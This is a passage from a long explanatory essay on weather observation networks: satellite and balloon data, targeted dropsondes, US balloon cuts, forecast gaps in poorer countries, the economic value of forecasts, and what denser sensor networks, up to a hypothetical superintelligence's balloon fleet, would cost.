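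When Britain's Met Office added the same data to its own system, its forecasts became worse. Bowler and Lewis (2025), in *Experiments with large number of GNSS-RO observations through the ROMEX collaboration*, traced the problem to a systematic mismatch. Between about 7 and 30 km up, the soundings differed from the model by about 0.05 per cent on average, and the system removed the mismatch by wrongly lowering the pressure surfaces beneath. Tripling the number of soundings strengthened this false correction, because the soundings shared the same error and averaging could not remove it. The extra data helped after Bowler and Lewis adjusted the calculation that links the model to the soundings.

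Even then, 20,000 soundings a day gave better forecasts than 35,000. The smaller set left out several satellites whose data may have been less reliable. To test whether this explained the result, Bowler and Lewis assembled another set of about 20,000 that included some of those satellites, and it gave worse forecasts than the first. When checked against balloon measurements, forecasts for the northern middle latitudes improved very little beyond a few thousand soundings, while those for the southern middle latitudes kept improving up to 20,000.

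### Sending instruments where the error will grow

Forecasters can try to get more from each observation by choosing where to make it. A forecast for Europe may depend heavily on the wind over one patch of the Atlantic two days earlier and hardly at all on the wind elsewhere. If computers can identify that patch in time, an aircraft can fly there and release dropsondes, instrument packages that fall on small parachutes and radio back the temperature, humidity, pressure and wind.

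Lorenz and Kerry Emanuel (1998) tested the idea on Lorenz's ring of variables, using 40 sites around an imaginary circle of latitude. The value at site j changes according to

dXⱼ/dt = (Xⱼ₊₁ − Xⱼ₋₂) Xⱼ₋₁ − Xⱼ + 8

The product term carries weather around the ring, the next term damps it, and the constant 8 drives it. Small errors spread eastward as they grow. Lorenz and Emanuel treated 20 neighbouring sites as land and the other 20 as ocean. Every six hours they gave the forecaster slightly noisy readings from all the land sites and one ocean site. They ran the experiment over five simulated years to compare ways of choosing the ocean site.

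In Lorenz and Emanuel's experiment, some strategies chose the ocean site that would most affect a particular place on land. Strategies that chose the site where the current estimate was probably most wrong gave better forecasts. The best one made several estimates from readings with different random errors added, then sent the observer to the ocean site where the estimates disagreed most. The experiment favoured targeting because half the model's ring of sites had no regular observations, and Lorenz and Emanuel wondered whether the result would hold in a better-observed world.

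In January and February 1997, the FASTEX campaign tested targeted observations over the North Atlantic, with aircraft releasing dropsondes upstream of storms heading for Europe. The extra data improved most of the short-range forecasts that researchers later reran but made some worse. American forecasters then started a regular Winter Storm Reconnaissance programme over the Pacific, and early studies reported clear benefits.

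Tom Hamill and colleagues (2013) reassessed the programme using the winter of 2011, when 98 flights released 776 dropsondes. They ran ECMWF's system with and without the dropsonde data and compared forecasts up to five days ahead for the places the flights were meant to help. On the whole, the data made no difference. To explain this, the team suggested that the forecasting system had improved, that other observations had become somewhat denser, and that the flights may have sampled the target areas too thinly.

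Kalman's formula shows why extra observations help less when routine coverage is better. A dropsonde with an error of 1 degree would cut a typical background temperature error over an ocean from 3 degrees to 0.95, a reduction of about two-thirds. If satellites had already brought the background error down to 0.5 degrees, the same dropsonde would cut it only to 0.45, or by about a tenth.

Buizza, Cardinali and colleagues (2007) measured the effect of targeted observations in ECMWF's forecasting system. If the Pacific had no other observations, data from the target areas would reduce the error in two-day forecasts downstream by about 28 per cent. With the usual observations in place, the reduction was 4 per cent. Targeting beat choosing areas at random in both cases, but the usual observations left much less error to remove.

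Targeted flights remain useful where satellites measure poorly, as in the thick cloud and heavy rain of a hurricane. *Hurricane forecasts have improved dramatically* (Tang, 2026) cites a study in which dropsonde data made hurricane track forecasts up to 24 per cent more accurate.

Extra observations have also helped forecasts of atmospheric rivers, the long, narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the rain on the US West Coast. Research and military aircraft have flown over them in most winters since 2016. Stone and colleagues (2020) used the US Navy's global model to calculate sensitivity scores for the 2018 flights. Each dropsonde reading helped more than twice as much as a reading from a North American weather balloon. On days with at least two flights, the dropsondes together reduced the global error in the 24-hour forecast about as much as the whole balloon network did. But the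 scores apply only to the first day and don't show how much longer a rain forecast for California stays useful.

### The American balloon cuts

Weather stations around the world normally launch balloons at the same two times each day. In February 2025 the US National Weather Service stopped launching them at Kotzebue, in Alaska, because it was short of staff. In March it did the same at Omaha and Rapid City and cut several other stations to one launch a day. The service lost about 15 per cent of its employees that year, according to The New Republic's *Weather Service Scrambles in Hurricane Season After Trump Purge* (2026), citing CBS News. In July 2026 a Bloomberg columnist wrote in The Korea Times that several stations between the Great Plains and the Northwest were still often skipping their morning launch.

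Nobody has yet measured a decline in forecast quality as a result, according to the column, but retired forecasters suspect one. In October 2025 weather models mispredicted a storm that displaced more than 1,000 people in Alaska, after the area had missed more than half of its scheduled launches in the preceding days. Rick Thoman, who forecast weather in Alaska for three decades, told CBS that it was "inconceivable" that the missing data had no effect. Some observers also blamed missing launches when forecasters failed to predict tornadoes in Kansas in April 2026. NOAA, the service's parent agency, denied that its launch schedule had caused it to miss any tornadoes, and said that tornadoes develop quickly and are hard to predict.

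The public record isn't enough to settle the matter, because some forecasts fail even with complete data. Suppose a region's forecast error typically varies by 30 per cent from day to day. Even if each day were independent of the others, the average over a year would be uncertain by about 1.6 per cent, and the difference between two years by about 2.2 per cent, so a real loss of accuracy of 1 per cent would be too small to detect. Staff losses and changes to the models during the same period also complicate the comparison.

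An observing-system experiment avoids this problem by comparing forecasts for the same days. Nobody can recover the soundings that stations have skipped, but researchers can take an earlier year with complete records, delete the soundings that stations would now skip, and rerun the forecasts to measure the average loss of accuracy. This couldn't prove why the Alaskan forecast failed, but rerunning several similar storms with and without their balloon data would show whether such a loss is large enough to matter.

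### Countries with few instruments

The country affected by the cuts is still among the best observed in the world. Where instruments are scarce, forecasts are much worse. Linsenmeier and Shrader compared ECMWF's temperature forecasts with station readings in each country, giving more weight to more populated places. On average, a seven-day forecast in a high-income country was about as accurate as a one-day forecast in a low-income one. Forecasts improved everywhere between 1985 and 2020, but those for low-income countries in 2011–2020 were only as good as those for high-income countries had been about 17 years earlier.

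Much of the gap in forecast accuracy between high- and low-income countries arises because many low-income countries are in the tropics, where thunderstorms drive much of the daily weather and make it hard to predict. Linsenmeier and Shrader trained a statistical model to predict each country's forecast accuracy from its location and the density of its weather stations and balloon launches.

| Share of the variation in accuracy between countries | All countries | Tropics |
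|---|---|---|
| Density of land stations | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| Density of balloon launches | 3.0% | 5.6% |

Location explained 59.7 per cent of the variation worldwide. Press reports, including news.at's *Wettervorhersagen in ärmeren Ländern deutlich ungenauer* (2026), rounded this up to two-thirds. About 40 per cent remained unexplained, and better instruments may not be able to remove it.

The 60 per cent also does not measure how much of the gap is beyond repair. Linsenmeier and Shrader cite recent simulations suggesting that some of the tropical difficulty comes from weaknesses in the models, which better models could remove. Some of the effect attributed to location may also come from missing instruments, because if every country in a region has few stations, the statistical model can attribute their poor forecasts to location. The station figures also count only a country's own instruments,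 although its forecasts depend partly on measurements made upwind, in other countries or at sea.

Sensitivity scores are more direct evidence for adding instruments in these regions. Linsenmeier and Shrader reproduce Met Office results for how much one surface observation contributes, on average, to global forecast accuracy, measured in millionths of a joule per kilogram of air.

| Region | Contribution of an average surface observation |
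|---|---|
| Europe | 0.3 |
| North and Central America | 0.6 |
| Asia | 1.6 |
| Africa | 2.3 |
| South America | 3.6 |

An observation in South America contributes 12 times as much to forecasts as one in Europe, and one in Africa contributes nearly eight times as much. As with the soundings and dropsondes, observations help most where there are few others. These figures are averages for existing observations, so observations from a new station would probably add somewhat less.

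Some of the improvement could come from existing stations reporting more often. At the two main hours for global forecasts, stations in high-income countries report more than twice as often as those in low-income countries. According to an opinion article in Down To Earth (2026), about one in ten of the required surface stations in Africa and one in five of the required balloon stations there report as global models need.

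Developers of AI models claim they can use satellites to close much of the gap in forecast accuracy between poorer and richer countries. *FuXi Weather* (2024) reports useful forecasts out to ten days over central Africa in a one-year test, compared with about two days for ECMWF's physics-based model. According to *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025), Google's rain forecasts for the next few hours are about as accurate in the tropics and poorer countries as ECMWF's model is in the middle latitudes and richer countries. Both results come from the developers. Independent checks will need rain gauges and thermometers in the tropics and poorer countries, because a forecast can match another model's estimate of the weather more closely without being more accurate.

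## What a better forecast is worth

A forecast has economic value only if it leads somebody to act differently. Most of the extra observations described so far have extended weather forecasts by hours. Whether those hours are worth the cost depends on who uses the forecast, what they can do about bad weather, and how much warning they need.

In 1966 the American engineer Ronald Howard showed how to put a price on information before anyone has seen it. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after a signal arrives instead of before. Tomasik (2007), in *Expected value of information*, sets out the calculation, which amounts to this:

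1. List the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and find the action with the best expected result.
2. For each signal that might arrive, update the probabilities and find the best action again.
3. Work out how much better the new choice does than the old one, using the updated probabilities.
4. Average these gains, weighting each by how likely its signal is.

The gains in step 3 are never negative, because the person can still make the old choice. If no possible signal would change the choice, the information is worth nothing, however accurate it is. If the signal reveals the true state for certain, the result is the value of perfect information, which is the most any instrument could be worth to that person.

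This guarantee applies to a single decision-maker who gets the signal free and updates correctly, but a public forecast can make a group worse off. Suppose two farmers whose valleys never flood in the same year plan to insure each other. If a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, the one whose valley will stay dry has no reason to sign, so neither can insure.

### One frost forecast, two users

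The cost-loss model is the standard way to value a weather forecast. A user can pay C to protect against an event that would otherwise cause a loss L. If the event has probability p, the average loss without protection is p × L, so the user should protect when p is greater than C/L.

Suppose frost comes on one night in five and, without protection, ruins $10,000 of a builder's concrete and $10,000 of an orchard owner's fruit. Protection costs the builder $2,000 a night and the orchard owner $500, so their cost-loss ratios are 0.2 and 0.05. Without a forecast, the builder loses an average of $2,000 a night whether he always protects the concrete or never does. The orchard owner does best by protecting the fruit every night.

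Now they both receive a yes-or-no frost forecast. Its hit rate H is the share of frosty nights that it predicts, and its false-alarm rate F is the share of frost-free nights on which it wrongly predicts frost. The table uses an assumed false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

| Forecast | Builder's average cost per night | Orchard owner's average cost per night |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $500 |
| Hit rate 70% | $1,040 | $710 |
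| Hit rate 80% | $880 | $520 |
| Hit rate 90% | $720 | $330 |
| Perfect | $400 | $100 |

With a hit rate of 70 per cent, the forecast misses frost on 6 per cent of all nights, which costs the builder an average of $600 a night. It predicts frost on 22 per cent of nights, and protecting on those nights adds $440 to that average.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives a general formula for the saving as a share of what a perfect forecast would save:

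V = [min(α, o) − F(1 − o)α + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

Here α is the cost-loss ratio, o is how often the event happens, and min(α, o) is the smaller of the two. V is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that saves nothing. V is highest for users whose α equals o, and for them it equals H − F. The builder is one of these users, so his V rises from 0.6 to 0.7 as the hit rate goes from 70 to 80 per cent.

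That improvement saves the builder $160 a night and the orchard owner nothing. She would lose money by following either forecast, so she ignores both and protects her orchard every night. The next improvement, from 80 to 90 per cent, saves the builder another $160 and the orchard owner $170. The forecast becomes useful to her only when its hit rate passes about 81 per cent.

Cheap protection can also reduce the value of a forecast. If the builder could protect his concrete for $500, he would be in the orchard owner's position and would have no use for the 80 per cent forecast. As noted earlier, people often cope with chaotic systems this way, by arranging not to need a prediction.

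### Why probabilities serve more people

A yes-or-no forecast has one level of caution built in, which suits some users and not others, while a probability forecast lets each user choose their own threshold for acting.

Suppose the frost forecast gives a 2 per cent chance of frost on half of all nights, a 20 per cent chance on three nights in ten, and a 65 per cent chance on two in ten. The orchard owner protects her trees whenever the chance is 20 per cent or more, and her average cost falls from $500 to $350. The builder acts only when the chance is 65 per cent and saves $900 a night. If the forecaster used the same information to issue a plain "yes" on the 65 per cent nights, the builder would still save $900, but the orchard owner would go back to ignoring the forecast. The probabilities therefore save her an average of $150 without any extra measurements.

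Richardson found the same pattern in ECMWF's five-day rain forecasts for the winter of 2001–02. The single forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 about 40 per cent of the value of a perfect one, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no value from it. Probabilities from ECMWF's ensemble were worth more to every user and useful to a much wider range of them. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI models. One day ahead, a single forecast has value only for ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, compared with 0.01 to 0.89 for an ensemble. For unusually strong winds, neither had any value from day seven.

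The users who gain from probabilities matter because real cost-loss ratios seem to be low. Richardson lists published estimates that are all below 0.2: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loading, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

A single accuracy score can therefore be a poor guide to value. For forecasts of heavy rain, ECMWF's ensemble scored 0.06 out of 1 on one common measure and 0.65 on another. The first score equals the average value over users spread evenly across all cost-loss ratios, most of whom have little use for a forecast of a rare event. The second is close to the value for the users who benefit most.

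The model omits several things that affect real users. Richardson shows that it still works when protection is partial, provided L counts only the loss the user can prevent. Users who fear a large loss should act at a lower probability than C/L. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns that users may get less than the calculated value if conditions change or if they chose their threshold from too few past cases. Repeated false alarms can also make people distrust and ignore warnings. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds this loss of trust to the model, along with losses that build up when one extreme event follows another, and finds that the value of forecasts is very sensitive to such assumptions.

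### Lives saved by temperature forecasts

The cost-loss model requires each user's costs, which researchers seldom know. Economists have therefore started to estimate the value of forecasts from what happens when the forecasts are wrong.

Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, matched all recorded deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the National Weather Service's next-day temperature forecasts. They compared days with the same actual temperature but different forecasts. More people died when the forecast was too mild, but deaths did not fall when it was too extreme. More accurate forecasts save lives because of this asymmetry. If forecasts that were too extreme prevented as many deaths as equally large errors in the mild direction caused, the errors would cancel out, and better forecasts would save nobody on balance.

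Halving the typical forecast error would save an estimated 2,200 lives a year. Subtracting what it costs people to act on the forecasts leaves an estimated net value of about $2.1 billion a year, a tenth of the value placed on those lives. Over the rest of the century, the net value comes to $112 billion, of which $22 billion arises because climate change will bring more dangerous heat. For comparison, the National Weather Service's entire budget is about $1 billion a year.

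Their method treats the extra deaths as proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error cuts those deaths to a quarter. A second halving would save only a quarter as many lives as the first, about 550 a year.

### Hurricane warnings

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022, county by county. The federal government spent about $36 million more on emergency protection in a county with forecast winds above 30 metres per second than in one forecast to have almost no wind. Where the forecast was 8 to 10 metres per second too low, damage per county was over $220 million higher than in counties with the same wind and an accurate forecast.

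To value accuracy without tracking every sandbag and evacuation, they estimated β, the amount by which costs rise with the square of the forecast error. If σ is the forecast's uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, then

value of a small reduction in uncertainty = 2σβ × the reduction

They estimate β at about $5.5 million for counties that had hurricane-force winds, and found no benefit elsewhere. At the average uncertainty of 1.4 metres per second, a small improvement is worth about $15.5 million per metre per second for each county and hurricane. This rate falls as σ shrinks, so removing all the uncertainty would be worth about $11 million, half of what the initial rate would give.

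Hurricane wind forecasts began to improve much faster after 2007, when the government started a programme to make them better. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress has cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 per cent, or about $2 billion per storm. The programme spent about $250 million between 2009 and 2019. Their estimate assumes that errors would otherwise have kept falling at the old rate of 0.4 per cent a year. It also includes gains from better models, computing and data assimilation, so it does not isolate the value of new observations.

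The estimate has changed a good deal between versions. In an earlier one, Molina and Rudik put the saving at 5 per cent and reported that the value of hurricane information had increasing returns. The current formula gives diminishing returns, partly because it uses the same average β however accurate forecasts become.

### News about the monsoon

Farmers in India must decide how much land to plant before they know when the monsoon will start. In *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast of the start date, insurance, or neither. The forecast came four to six weeks before the rains, far beyond the range of daily weather forecasts.

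Farmers' responses depended on what they had expected. Those who learned that the season would be worse than they had thought planted much less land and spent less on some supplies. Those who received good news planted more, spent more and, in at least some cases, made higher profits. This fits the theory of information, which predicts that a forecast confirming what a farmer already believes gives the farmer no reason to change plans. The experiment varied who received the forecast but not its accuracy. Where people lack access to an existing forecast, delivering it may achieve more than adding another instrument would.

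### When to stop adding observations

The usual rule is to keep adding observations until the next one costs more than it is worth. We can use the squared-error result to find that point. By the square-root rule, the squared error is proportional to 1/N for N independent stations.

Suppose forecast errors cost a country $100 million a year divided by the number of stations it runs, and each station costs $10,000 a year. The hundredth station saves about $10,100 a year, slightly more than it costs. The next would save about $9,900, so the country should stop at 100.

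If stations became a hundred times cheaper, the best number of stations would rise only tenfold, to 1,000. The error would be about 3.2 times smaller, which would extend the forecast by only 1.7 doubling times, or a little over three days if errors double every two days.

The rule also suggests how much to spend on warnings further ahead. Keeping the original accuracy one doubling time further ahead would take four times as many stations, or 400. Even with errors costing four times as much at that range, the rule gives only 200 stations, because it is cheaper to accept a somewhat worse forecast than to keep the error constant.

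Real networks often reach the stopping point sooner, because their readings overlap and share errors. The point also differs between users, as Richardson shows for computing power. Increasing an ensemble from 10 forecasts to 50 helps everyone, but beyond that most of the gain goes to users with low cost-loss ratios who worry about rare events. For events that happen 1 per cent of the time, an ensemble of several hundred forecasts could still be worthwhile.

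In much of the world, more weather observations would be worth far more than they cost. *The Value of Surface-based Meteorological Observation Data*, a World Bank report (Kull, Riishojgaard and Varley), estimates that collecting and sharing more surface observations would bring over $5 billion a year in benefits, not counting lives saved. In WMO's *New study shows socio-economic benefits of weather observations* (2021), Kull puts the return in the countries with the sparsest data at more than $25 for every dollar invested. This figure is a modelled average for a whole programme, so the last station built would return less. Even so, the programme would lose money only if the average were more than 25 times too high.

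The 25 dollars are a global total, which helps explain why the gaps persist. A station in a poor country improves forecasts for its neighbours and the rest of the world, but the country itself pays for it. If the country receives less than a twenty-fifth of the benefit, it loses money on the station even though the world as a whole gains. WMO and its partners have set up a fund to pay for such stations. PreventionWeb's *The value of surface-based meteorological observation data* adds that the benefits depend on local services that can turn the readings into useful warnings.

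### When value arrives all at once

The stopping rule can fail badly if the value of accuracy doesn't fall steadily. Suppose a coastal city needs 60 hours to evacuate, and its officials will order an evacuation only when they know a hurricane's path to within 100 km. They now know it that well only 48 hours ahead. If errors double every two days, gaining the missing 12 hours means cutting the initial error by 16 per cent, which takes about 41 per cent more independent readings.

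With 1,000 readings today, roughly the first 400 extra ones would achieve nothing, and the next 15 or so would make the evacuation possible. At $50,000 each, the extra readings would cost about $21 million in total. An official who judged them one at a time would never buy the first, even if a timely evacuation saved $100 million. The right comparison is between the total value and total cost of each possible network.

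The orchard owner's forecast is likewise worthless to her until its hit rate passes 81 per cent. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that something similar holds under broad conditions. The first tiny amount of information has no value at the margin, because a signal that barely changes the odds barely changes the best decision.

These jumps mostly disappear when a forecast has many users. One town needs 60 hours of notice and another needs 20, and storms differ in how early their paths become clear, so each small improvement gives somebody enough notice. The totals are still somewhat uneven. In Molina and Rudik's data, a county received only about $4 million in extra protective spending when forecast winds were between 20 and 25 metres per second, a ninth of what it received when they were above 30.

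Economists know less about the value of earlier forecasts than about the value of more accurate ones. Molina and Rudik averaged the forecasts issued one, two and three days before landfall because some measures, such as temporary levees, need more notice than others, such as sending generators to hospitals. They therefore can't tell from their figures what a fourth day would be worth, and they leave the timing of forecasts to future research.

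## How densely the planet could be measured, and at what cost

The cost of a denser observing network depends on how many instruments it needs. In *Chaos*, the science writer James Gleick imagines perfect sensors one foot apart, from the ground to the top of the atmosphere, and an infinitely powerful computer to process their readings. He concludes that the computer still couldn't predict whether Princeton, New Jersey, will have sun or rain on a day one month away, because errors would spread from the gaps between the sensors.

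If the atmosphere ends 100 km up, Gleick's network needs about 1.8 × 10²¹ sensors. They would still be 40 to 60 times too far apart to recover the smallest eddies near the ground from the larger ones.

A more modest network would cover only the lowest 10 km, which hold about three-quarters of the air. That layer has a volume of about 5.1 billion cubic kilometres, so the network would need about 5 billion sensors spaced 1 km apart. Halving the spacing multiplies that number by eight.

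Lorenz's 1969 calculation gives a rough idea of what denser sensors would add to a forecast. Sensors 1 km apart can detect motions down to about 2 km across. Errors in smaller motions take at most about 20 minutes to grow to that size, so measuring all of those motions could delay the forecast's failure by no more than about 20 minutes. By the turnover-time rule, placing the sensors ten times closer together divides the remaining possible gain by about 4.6.

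| Spacing | Sensors in the lowest 10 km | Forecast time gained over the row above | Most that finer sensors could still add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 million | | 1.5 hours |
| 1 km | 5 billion | 73 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 m | 5 trillion | 16 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10 m | 5 quadrillion | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 m | 5 quintillion | 45 seconds | 12 seconds |

These times are calculated for perfect readings, perfect equations and Lorenz's simplified picture of turbulence, and could be several times too high or too low. Even if the true times are five times as long, Gleick's sensors would extend the forecast by less than two hours compared with sensors a kilometre apart.

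### What the present network costs

Weather services launch roughly 1,500 balloons a day from some 900 sites, which would be about 750 km apart if spread evenly over the globe. A flight costs a few hundred dollars, so at $300 each the world's launches cost about $160 million a year. Around 10,000 land stations exchange surface readings internationally. Spread evenly over land, they would be some 120 km apart. A station's instruments typically cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, plus yearly upkeep. Airliners send several hundred thousand reports a day at little extra cost, but only from the routes they fly.

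The World Meteorological Organization says 85 per cent of the globe lacks weather data, according to Axios' *WindBorne raises $6M for weather balloons* (2023). That figure makes sense only for direct measurements, because satellites observe the whole planet.

Satellites are the most expensive part of the system. The next American geostationary programme, GeoXO, was to have six satellites and cost $19.6 billion between 2020 and 2055, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NOAA's Geostationary Extended Observations (GeoXO) Satellite Program and Issues for Congress* (2026). The contracts for the spacecraft and all five types of instrument came to about $3.8 billion, less than a fifth of the total, so cheaper hardware alone would save only part of the money.

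In 2025 the Trump administration ordered NOAA to cut the programme, which now has four satellites and two types of instrument, an imager and a sounder that measures temperature and moisture at different heights. NOAA's latest budget request puts the cost at $11.9 billion. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, puts it at about $13 billion, and news.at's *US-Wettersatelliten* reports that NOAA has not yet produced an independent estimate. At $13 billion over 35 years, the programme costs about $370 million a year, more than twice the estimated annual cost of all the world's balloon launches.

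The saving also risks a gap in coverage. The current spare satellite will probably reach the end of its life in October 2032, a few months before the first GeoXO satellite is fully ready. If one of the two active satellites failed in that period, the United States would lose continuous coverage of part of its area. Business Today also quotes the GAO as saying it is "unclear whether GeoXO will improve, or even continue," what the current generation does.

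An older GAO study, reported by ExecutiveGov, put the cost of NOAA's polar-orbiting satellites at $11 billion.

### Cheaper instruments

An ordinary weather balloon rises for a couple of hours and bursts. The Californian company WindBorne makes balloons that stay up for weeks and steer by changing height to catch winds blowing in the right direction. They repeatedly climb and descend between 1 and 20 km, according to Infobae's *La tecnología que Estados Unidos usará para monitorear el clima* (2026). Axios reported in 2023 that WindBorne's balloons cost the same as standard ones. The company was launching two a day then and now has about 700 in the air, or one for every 730,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface.

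The company aims to keep 10,000 balloons aloft at once, about 225 km apart. If each balloon costs $1,000, including the launch and the satellite link, and lasts three weeks, this would take about 174,000 balloons and $174 million a year, roughly what the world now spends on ordinary balloon launches.

There is less evidence of the quality of WindBorne's data and forecasts than of the company's growth. In August 2026 it steered a balloon into the eye of a typhoon, which is hard to measure by other means. WindBorne says its forecasting model beats ECMWF's traditional system, but TechRadar's *The US Air Force is spending millions on data* notes that this is the company's own assessment. The Air Force has agreed to buy up to $49 million of WindBorne's data by 2033 and has so far ordered $1.7 million of it.

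Small satellites have a better-tested record, at least for radio occultation. PlanetiQ (2026), which sells such soundings, says that NOAA, ECMWF and Britain's Met Office all use its data. The Met Office earlier had trouble with a large batch of soundings from many satellites, which shows that cheap data still need careful correction. NOAA's *Radio Occultation Architecture Analysis of Alternatives Phase 1 Executive Summary* (2025) found it harder to cover the whole globe often enough than to reach the required number of observations. Adding satellites doesn't automatically fill the gaps, because without varied, coordinated orbits they keep passing over the same places at the same times of day.

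Other small satellites carry microwave sounders, which measure temperature and humidity through cloud. Spire launched a compact demonstrator in January 2026, according to *Spire adds hyperspectral sounder and Myriota payloads on SpaceX Twilight launch* (Oxford, 2026). Spire's rival Tomorrow.io completed its first constellation of radars and sounders the same month. The company's press release, *Tomorrow.io Announces DeepSky, the World's First AI-Native Space-Based Weather-Sensing Constellation* (2026), claims that observations now limit AI forecasts more than algorithms or computing power do. Tomorrow.io has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells observations, and Craig and Selz's estimate of the gain from better assimilation suggests otherwise.

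Hundreds of millions of phones already contain a pressure sensor. Near the ground, air pressure falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 metres of height, so carrying a phone up one flight of stairs lowers its reading by nearly 0.4 hectopascals. A forecaster who doesn't know which floor the phone is on can mistake that drop for a change in the weather. Comparing a phone's readings over time can remove much of this error, but phones still measure only surface conditions and only where people live.

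Drones can carry better instruments than balloons up a few kilometres and bring them back for reuse, but they need a base nearby and can't fly safely in severe icing or very strong wind. Lidar, which bounces laser light off particles and air molecules, can measure wind where drones and balloons don't reach. The European Space Agency's Aeolus satellite did this from 2018 to 2023, and ECMWF used its data in forecasts. Thick cloud blocks the laser, so lidar can't measure wind inside the storms where the data would often help most.

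### Why satellites can't see everything

The smallest detail that a telescope or dish can distinguish is roughly

1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the dish

A microwave sounder 800 km up, working at a wavelength of 5 mm with a dish 1 metre wide, can distinguish features about 5 km across. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, the same dish could distinguish only features about 220 km across or larger. Seeing 5 km detail from there would take a dish 44 metres wide. Infrared light has a much shorter wavelength, so a 30 cm telescope in geostationary orbit can distinguish features about 1.5 km across, but cloud blocks infrared.

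The vertical detail is poorer still. A sounder measures radiation from overlapping layers of air, which can be several kilometres thick, and a computer has to work out the temperature at each height. Even with more wavelengths and larger dishes, the radiation from each layer remains mixed with radiation from its neighbours. Fine measurements throughout the atmosphere therefore need instruments in the air.

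### From smart dust to balloons

In 2000 a group of American engineers proposed measuring the atmosphere with more than 10,000 disposable probes, each 0.05 to 0.1 mm across, drifting on the wind. They called the idea Global Environmental Micro Sensors, or GEMS. Dreher, Manobianco and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing The Forecast Impacts of Simulated GEMS Observations*, simulated a larger version with probes of about 10 cm. In the simulation, some 4,000 weather stations in the Northern Hemisphere each released a probe every two hours for 30 days, 1,335,240 in all. If they all stayed up and spread evenly, they would be about 14 km apart. The team also ran a preliminary two-day forecast test, but the simulated readings did not yet include realistic errors, so the test can't show how much real probes would help.

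A feasibility study for NASA found dust-sized probes impractical. Dreher, Manobianco and colleagues explain in *Global Environmental Micro Sensors Test Operations in the Natural Environment* that an antenna that small can't send radio signals over several kilometres, because it is far shorter than the radio waves. They add that solar power needs a panel of hundreds of square centimetres, and that a probe without a balloon falls. A water droplet a tenth of a millimetre across sinks at about 25 cm per second, so it would fall 10 km in about 11 hours.

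The engineers ended up with a helium balloon 1.2 metres wide, carrying up to 170 grams. Its tests showed how cheap sensors go wrong:

- The humidity sensor read too low in very damp air and too high in dry air, and repeated the same error each day, so averaging would not remove it.
- Below −30°C the temperature sensors iced up and stopped working until the ice melted.
- A single radio message reached the satellite less than 40 per cent of the time. Sending three backup copies raised the success rate above 90 per cent in bench tests.
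- Two flights failed in March 2007. A third lasted more than seven hours with about 75 per cent reliability, but lost its position after 60 km, probably because an antenna slipped.

Better engineering has already overcome some of these faults, as WindBorne's fleet shows. The amount of data is not a serious obstacle either. Each GEMS message had 144 bits, so 5 billion probes reporting every ten minutes would send about 1.2 billion bits per second, which one optical fibre can easily carry.

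### Helium, airliners and shade

Filling five billion balloons with helium would use about five years of the world's production, since each needs at least 0.17 cubic metres to lift 170 grams. WindBorne uses hydrogen, which is plentiful but flammable. At 145 grams per balloon, the equipment would weigh about 740,000 tonnes. If the balloons lasted three weeks, some 13 million tonnes of plastic and electronics would fall on land and sea every year, about a fifth of the weight of the world's electronic waste in 2022.

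The balloons would also obstruct aircraft. An airliner sweeps out a path with a cross-section of roughly 200 square metres, including the width of the balloons it could touch. On a 5,000 km flight through air with one balloon in every cubic kilometre, it would hit one on average unless somebody steered it or the balloons clear. A United Airlines jet collided with a WindBorne balloon in 2025. The small size of the sensor package prevented serious damage, according to MForum.ru's *Данные вместо формул* (2026), but one collision per flight would ground air traffic.

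At finer spacings the network would change the weather it was measuring, because its solar panels would block sunlight. If each sensor needs a 200 square centimetre panel, the panels of a network with 10-metre spacing would have a total area equal to a fifth of the Earth's surface. At 100 metres they would cover only 0.02 per cent, which is small but not obviously negligible.

A single drifting sensor matters much less. The Physics Today letter *butterfly effects* argues that a butterfly in Brazil can't cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between molecules damps out such a small disturbance. Bandak and colleagues' results suggest that small disturbances can grow in turbulent air, but molecular motion already supplies plenty of them there. Either way, the small wakes of a few hundred thousand balloons would hardly reduce how far ahead the weather can be forecast.

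### Two cases for a superintelligence

How many sensors a superintelligence could deploy depends on its factories as well as its intelligence. Current spending on AI data centres gives a sense of how much an industry can build when it has strong reasons to.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to invest between $720 and $740 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Fitzgerald's (2026) tally of their plans in *Follow the CAPEX*. That is nearly three times as much as two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* calculates that these companies and Oracle recently spent about $2.5 billion a day. At that rate, they would spend the cost of the revised GeoXO programme in just over five days.

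The low case assumes present technology and 1 per cent of the four companies' yearly spending. The high case assumes all of that spending, along with much cheaper and longer-lasting balloons. Both cases put the yearly spending at $730 billion and ignore limits on airspace.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per year | $7.3 billion | $730 billion |
| Cost of each balloon, with launch and communication | $1,000 | $100 |
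| Time in the air | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Balloons in the air at once | 420,000 | 1.8 billion |
| Average distance between balloons on a map | 35 km | 0.5 km |

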